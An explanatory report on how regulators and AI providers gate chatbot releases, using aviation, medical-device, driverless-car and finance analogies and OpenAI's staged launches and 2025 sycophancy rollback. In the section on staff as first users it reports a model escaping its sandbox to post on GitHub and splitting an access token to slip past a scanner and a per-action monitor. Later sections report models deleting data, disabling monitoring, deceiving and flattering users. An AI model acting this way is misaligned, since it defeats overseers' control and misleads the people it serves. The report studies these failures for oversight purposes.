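A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that it counts as generative. UpDoc's maker advertises its app as the first FDA-cleared software with language models that talk to patients. These statements can both be true if FDA regards the app's fixed dosing calculation as the medical function and the language model as a way to communicate with it. FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

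On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy. Software is usually tested on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage of the paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors are assessed, with standard tests of competence followed by checks in realistic settings.

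The amount of evidence required would depend on the risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates each function by how strongly it directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash rates low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care rates high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. A function for patients may rate higher than one for doctors because patients cannot check the output.

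FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of the software in one population. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

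That reluctance is understandable. Under accelerated approval, drug companies can be slow to finish their studies once they are earning money from a product. The proposed clinician reviews would at least cover answers that nobody had complained about. But many medical devices would run on another company's language model, which that company might update without involving the device maker. A review of last month's answers might then describe a model no longer in use.

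The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets a few companies release products without prior authorization while they gather data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Patients, doctors and companies had filed hundreds of comments on general policy by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, but Covington warns that formal guidance may take months or years. That guidance may not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which currently fall outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive.

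### How far from an airport may a twin-engine plane fly?

For decades, US airlines had to keep twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, so that a plane that lost one engine could land before the other failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can now approve longer routes under rules called ETOPS (extended operations). It first allowed 120 minutes in 1985. Trans World Airlines then flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris, burning about 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than a three-engine aircraft on the same route, according to EncycloReader. The FAA allowed 180 minutes from 1988.

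The permitted distance depends largely on how often engines shut down in flight. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets these limits for aircraft that qualify through experience in service:

| Flying time from an airport, on one engine | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
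| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

The rate is a 12-month average across all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine combination. A manufacturer whose rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 can get approval for 120 minutes only if it also lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

A little arithmetic shows why a lower shutdown rate can justify a longer distance. If r is the number of shutdowns per engine-hour, then:

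chance of losing both engines ≈ (2 × flight hours × r) × (diversion hours × r)

The first bracket is the chance that either engine stops during the flight, and the second is the chance that the other stops on the way to an airport. For an eight-hour flight, the risk of losing both is about 1 in 12.5 million with a two-hour diversion at the 120-minute limit, and about 1 in 52 million with a three-hour diversion at the 180-minute limit. The risk is lower in the second case, even though the airport is further away, because the formula multiplies by the shutdown rate twice and by the diversion time only once.

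The formula assumes that the engines fail independently. In May 1983, mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. The crew shut one engine down as it lost oil, and then the other two stopped. They restarted the first engine and landed in Miami. ETOPS rules now limit when airlines can have the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. Copies of the same chatbot don't fail independently either, so asking a second copy is a poor way to check the first.

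Before applying by this route, a manufacturer normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service. Under the strictest limit on shutdown rates, a fleet that flew all those hours in one year could have at most two shutdowns. An engine whose true rate was twice the limit would still have about a 12% chance of two or fewer, so the FAA also reviews the circumstances and cause of every shutdown. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires manufacturers to continue to keep shutdown rates low after approval.

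Instead of building up a service record, a manufacturer can seek approval for wider use before an aircraft has carried any passengers. It must apply lessons from its earlier aircraft, run the engines through long tests, and fly full-length diversions with one engine off. Boeing obtained approval for its 777 this way in 1995. This approach relies on engineers knowing most of the ways an engine can fail.

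### Near misses and airworthiness directives

An engine shutdown is hard to miss, but often only the crew know about a navigation mistake that does no damage. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

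The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read each report and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days.

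Like reports of drug side effects, these reports cannot show how often a mistake happens. They also depend on the person realising that something went wrong. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude will often find out within minutes from an instrument or a controller, but the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin would have nothing to report because he would not know that anything was wrong. A confidential reporting system for chatbots might get more information from pharmacists and lawyers who hear clients repeat bad advice, or from the provider's employees.

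When the FAA finds a dangerous defect that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive. Owners must inspect, repair or ground those aircraft by a deadline. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines had inspected them. It acted after a single failure because it already knew which aircraft shared the design.

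### How Boeing presented a large change as a small one

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amended version of the 737, which first flew in 1967, rather than as a new aircraft. This let Boeing concentrate on showing that the differences were safe. One difference was its larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how the nose rose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that compensated by automatically pushing the nose down.

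Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. But the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who made that decision did not know how much more powerful it had become.

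Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so Boeing had a financial reason to keep the differences between the two models looking small.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA issued a directive reminding pilots of an existing emergency procedure, without naming MCAS. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the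 aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

Any rule that treats small changes more leniently needs someone independent to judge which changes count as small. A chatbot provider can change its model's behaviour on thousands of subjects by adding one sentence to its standing instructions, so the length of an edit doesn't indicate how much testing it needs.

### Driverless cars in California

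California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver in the car, and then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. They must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

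A requirement of 50,000 test miles can expose common faults but provides almost no evidence about the fatality rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The mileage requirement is therefore only a minimum, and regulators have to rely on the safety case and on evidence gathered after deployment.

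Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed all these stages by August 2023, when California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The state's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency ten days later. Cruise disputed this account. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety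 information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of impact, whoever was at fault. In 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The Cruise case shows why a regulator also needs access to the underlying records, because a company can file a required report on time and leave out the most important fact.

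California's new rules for autonomous vehicles add system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking to the data companies must report, which can reveal problems before anyone is hurt. The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving conditions. The DMV previously relied on Cruise's agreement to reduce its fleet, but it can now require such a reduction without suspending the company.

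Driverless fleets are still small. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest US operator, recalled 3,067 cars to update their software because they could drive past stopped school buses. Much of the evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. The district reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. The cameras recorded violations that passengers in the cars might not have noticed or had any reason to complain about.

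### Financial sandboxes

Financial advice is often a credence good, because a saver may not learn for decades that a pension recommendation was bad. In 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a "regulatory sandbox" where firms can test new services on real customers. The FCA agrees limits with each firm, such as the number of customers and the length of the test. It also expects the firm to have a plan for ending the test safely and to be able to compensate customers for losses from the test.

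In some tests of automated investment advice, qualified advisers checked the software's recommendations to catch unsuitable advice even if customers were pleased with it. This is affordable for a few hundred customers but not for millions. In 2017 the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that had finished testing in the sandbox's first group were moving towards a wider launch. That suggests the sandbox helps firms reach the market, but it does not show that their products served customers well.

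The FCA has since created AI Live Testing, in which it works with firms to assess AI systems that they are using or about to use with customers. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The firms remain responsible for following the usual rules.

A duty to compensate customers gives a firm a reason to keep a test small and prevent losses. But customers will not claim for advice they never recognise as bad. The duty would be stronger if the firm also had to check a sample of its advice and contact the customers affected.

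### What each rule needs in order to work

| Rule | What it permits or requires | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change control plan | Future changes without a new application | A stated use, changes that the maker can foresee, and tests with clear pass marks |
| Ordered post-market study | Evidence on a device already in use | Patients whom researchers can follow, and a regulator willing to act on the results |
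| ETOPS | Longer routes as engines prove reliable | A failure that crews always notice, accurate flying hours, and engines that fail independently |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Warnings before an accident | People who recognise their own mistakes and do not fear punishment for reporting them |
| Airworthiness directive | Repair or grounding of every affected aircraft | A record of which aircraft share the defect, and the power to stop them flying |
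| Driverless permits | Testing with a driver, then without one, then commercial service | Honest crash reports, access to the raw data, and the power to shrink a fleet |
| Financial sandbox | A limited test on real customers | A cap on exposure, expert checks, and losses that someone can trace to the test |

ETOPS is the most attractive of these rules for a chatbot provider because it ties each increase in exposure to a measured failure rate. To use it, the provider would first have to find a substitute for the engine shutdown, a failure that someone reliably notices and everyone counts the same way.

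## How are conversational models released today?

Providers already release conversational models in steps, and they can stop a release at some of them. Their published reasons for stopping mostly concern misuse, or models that go beyond their instructions. Ordinary wrong answers carry much less weight in the process.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued the text a user typed. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest of four sizes, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

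OpenAI wanted to see whether people misused the smaller versions, and to give researchers time to build tools to detect machine-written text. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, people gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next largest model's. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version.

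These stages varied the size of the model, but the number of users was unlimited from the start. How people used a small, clumsy model was weak evidence of how they would use a more fluent one. OpenAI also could not take back a version that people had downloaded. It did not fully control the timing either, because two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model in August.

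When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and admitted users from a waiting list, so the company could monitor use and revoke access. But in November 2022 it opened ChatGPT to everyone at once as a free "research preview".

### The steps before a launch

By 2025, OpenAI had a longer process for releasing new versions of ChatGPT's models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process and the changes OpenAI promised after rolling back a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The table also shows what had changed by November 2026.

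| Step | What happens | Role in spring 2025 | Change since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use | Employees use the model for real work | Not listed as a step | A stage of its own, with a safety review before it |
| Offline evaluations | The model answers fixed sets of test questions | Informed the decision | OpenAI promised that poor results on behaviour could block a launch |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Informed the decision | OpenAI promised to give them more weight |
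| Safety evaluations | Tests for misuse and for answers on subjects such as suicide | Could block, mostly over misuse | Deception and exceeding instructions have also stopped a release |
| Red teaming | Staff and outsiders try to make the model cause harm | Part of the safety evaluations for the most capable models | Continued during a restricted preview in 2026 |
| Small A/B test | Some users get the new version, and OpenAI compares them with users of the old one | Informed the decision | OpenAI promised that good results would not override other concerns |
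| Rollout | The new version reaches everyone | Could be over in two days | Selected organisations sometimes go first |

In the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures can improve while undetected errors increase. Some expert testers thought the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

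OpenAI tested for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, but at the time it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. In May 2025 it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch and give direct feedback.

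OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter rules for the most severe risks. If a model's capabilities reach a level called High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks they create before deploying it. At the next level, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. A drug trial's data monitoring committee also only advises, but its members come from outside the company.

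Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each company tests its most capable models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, and adds safeguards to models that have them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Google often calls a new model "experimental" or a "preview" before making it generally available, but many people may be able to use it before then. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It published the model card, a short public report on the model's tests, about three weeks after the first release and made the model generally available in June. The number of people with access in March is a better measure of how well Google limits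 exposure than the "experimental" label.

### Staff as the first users

OpenAI gave some employees limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and in 2026 it learned from them that its tests were missing important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model handled a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the barriers around it and posted its results on GitHub.

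In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable to a monitor that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows an entire task and can interrupt it. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

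More restrictions followed, including some on training and testing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing gained access to outside systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

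OpenAI then added a mandatory alignment test before staff could use a model called GPT-6 Astra more widely, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). An aligned model does what its users and developers intend and stays within the limits they set. By November, OpenAI described three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also examines alerts triggered by employees' use before a public release.

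Employees are well placed to find some failures. An engineer who asks a model to delete three virtual machines will probably notice if it deletes three others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's safety tests, describes GPT-5.6 Sol making this mistake. But employees mostly see failures in the kind of work they do. A programmer at OpenAI is no more likely than anyone else to know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous. OpenAI cautions that its findings from internal coding work do not directly measure safety for outside users.

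### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models but did not release them to the public. It had shown the US government its plans and the models' abilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this group as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". The administration had approved each partner, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 partners.

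Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government could examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still working out the details when OpenAI announced its preview. OpenAI may still have been under pressure to take part. Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline that same month to comply with a government directive, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing a request could have serious consequences.

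OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that such a process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses and network defenders. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release, while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for later models.

The objection has some force for a model that helps people find and repair security flaws, because attackers can exploit those flaws while defenders wait. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a working attack on its own. But OpenAI acknowledged that no set of tests could cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and this uncertainty was one of its reasons for a phased release.

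The preview ended after 13 days. OpenAI began releasing the models to the public on 9 July with the administration's approval (Quartz, 2026). The Department of Commerce gave that approval after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. There were still no binding standards for which tests a model had to pass.

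OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they hindered legitimate work. For example, a filter meant to stop attackers might also block a security engineer testing her own company's network. Outside experts kept trying to defeat the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI had already run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards in many situations. The search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip.

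A preview of this kind could reveal very little about ordinary wrong answers. The partners used the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through the company's interface for software developers, but not through ChatGPT. After about 20 organisations, the next group to get the models was the general public. A drug maker usually tests a medicine on hundreds or thousands of the patients it is meant for before releasing it to the public.

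### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the next few days.

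OpenAI also presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to go beyond its task. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model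 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

A provider that tested only its major versions thoroughly could have missed the deterioration in GPT-6.1 Astra, because the change from 6 to 6.1 suggests a minor update. Regulators faced a similar problem with the 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as a modest change to an existing aircraft.

The decision is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a planned release, even at a company with strong competitors. It is less clear how poor the results must be. OpenAI had also found GPT-5.6 Sol more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended, sometimes by deleting data or disabling monitoring without permission. It released that model because such behaviour was still rare. OpenAI has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was considerably worse or the company had raised its standards after the July incident.

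Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. OpenAI had by then moved some way toward that position. Earlier in September, Lehane, its head of global affairs, had called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests and independent assessments. This is compatible with the company's complaint in June that the government was controlling access to a model before settling on a standard. Common tests would also make it easier to compare companies' decisions.

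OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Plus and Pro subscribers and users at businesses and universities could use it the same day in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI rated this model Critical for cybersecurity too, so a Critical rating does not by itself lead to a long restricted preview. OpenAI makes most of its decisions about a model before ordinary subscribers get it, based on tests and use by its own staff.

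### Is there a gate for wrong answers?

The rules for severe risks largely leave out factual accuracy. Besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the EU's AI Act. It sorts risks into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. A chatbot that confidently gave thousands of people the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction would not fit any of these categories.

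In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let hallucination block a launch. The promise applies to ordinary errors, and OpenAI may well have acted on it in unannounced decisions. A year later, however, the GPT-5.6 card's section on hallucinations described a test and its results without giving an error rate that would have stopped the release. OpenAI reported that Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that users had reported.

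Another weakness of the test as a gate is that it uses only past conversations in which users flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details from these conversations and had the new model answer them. It counted how often the model repeated the flagged error and how often it made any error at all. The second count can pick up mistakes that the user missed, but the conversation with the man who gave the warfarin answer a thumbs-up would never be included. A new model could therefore do better on this test while getting worse on questions where users don't notice the errors.

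OpenAI used these conversations because they are especially likely to produce errors, which makes them a sensible choice for finding mistakes. A test on random conversations would need many more answers to find as many, and someone with the right knowledge would have to check each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again lists performance on user-flagged cases as the only test under hallucinations.

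The GPT-5.6 card includes tests of medical answers that do not depend on complaints. Sol scored 60.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5. It scored 57.0 on the more general HealthBench, almost unchanged from GPT-5.5. Both benchmarks award points for meeting set criteria, so a score of 57 does not mean that 43% of answers are wrong. An answer could earn many points for clear advice about a sore knee but omit an important drug interaction. A gate would need to count dangerous answers separately, and the card's section on HealthBench sets no pass mark.

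OpenAI also used a method called deployment simulation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, whether or not anyone had complained about them. An automated grader checked the answers for several kinds of misbehaviour, including made-up facts. OpenAI did not consider the increases it found particularly risky, because it estimated that made-up facts were very rare and knew the grader was imprecise at detecting them. This measurement might support a gate, but OpenAI does not yet trust it much for that purpose.

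A gate for cyberattacks is easier to write than one for wrong answers. Testers can agree on whether a model broke into a network, and a single success may be enough to justify stronger safeguards. Every conversational model gives some wrong answers, so the gate has to specify how many are acceptable, on which subjects and with what consequences. A provider may also be reluctant to publish that number, because journalists and claimants' lawyers would quote it.

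## Which errors do users notice?

In April 2025, people in a small trial preferred a new version of ChatGPT to the existing one, and OpenAI then released it to everyone. The trial's satisfaction figures were misleading. Users complained almost at once that the new version flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Whether users would notice a wrong answer about the blood thinner warfarin as quickly depends on what made the flattery so easy to notice.

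### The GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test of these, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

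The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem, which researchers call sycophancy, or flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. OpenAI, however, says some testers worried about tone and style but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so nobody could measure the testers' unease, and the company relied on the figures it had.

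OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". As a joke, someone asked ChatGPT to judge a plan for a café that would serve soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a more worrying case, in which a Reddit user said ChatGPT had told them it was proud of them for stopping their medication.

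OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. On Sunday Altman said that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to CTV News. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the earlier instructions, including one to "try to match the user's vibe". On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on Tuesday and a longer one on 2 May.

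### How thumbs-up ratings can teach flattery

When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the other signals and 0.4 on the rating signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the rating signal counts for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.63. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training can produce a flattering model even if no one wants one.

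OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

The A/B test could not reveal the fault because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, which are closely related to the new training signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to earn them in a trial as well, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

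An A/B test can detect sycophancy if someone measures it directly. When OpenAI tried GPT-5 on some users later in 2025, it measured sycophancy in their conversations and found 69% less than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users.

Besides promising to let behaviour problems block a launch, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That may reduce flattery, since people can tire of it. But long-term satisfaction can miss errors that users don't notice, as the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin could stay satisfied for years.

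### What the public caught and what it missed

The speed of the rollback is good evidence that users can expose a fault that a provider's tests missed. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The flattery could appear in a conversation on any subject, and no one needed special knowledge to recognise it. People could also compare ChatGPT's tone with its tone a week earlier. Those who disliked it posted examples that others could judge, whereas in an A/B test a few thumbs-down ratings can be outweighed in a favourable average.

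Users reacted mainly to a sudden change. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Its return caused no comparable outcry, perhaps because people had got used to it or because it was less extreme.

In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were an early warning, though they read as praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Individual cases cannot show how many crises the chatbot caused, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

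Complaints can also increase when a fault becomes rarer. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used AI models to classify Reddit posts about chatbots before and after new releases. GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o, but when it replaced GPT-4o, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, the largest increase for any OpenAI release in the study. Some users felt they had lost a companion. Others said the new model had broken their writing or coding routines, which may have been a real fault. Reddit users are not typical of all users, but a provider that counted only angry posts could have concluded that it should restore the flattery.

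OpenAI faced pressure in that direction. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Experiments with flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that was instructed either to endorse or to disapprove of what they had done.

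People who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right, with average ratings 25% higher in the live chats and 43% and 62% higher in the two experiments with imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated their chance of using it again 13% higher.

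In the live chats, the flattering version's quality ratings were about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. That is a modest effect on one person, but an A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect it and favour the flattering version.

In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants often described a flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had flattered or criticised them, so many apparently did not recognise the flattery.

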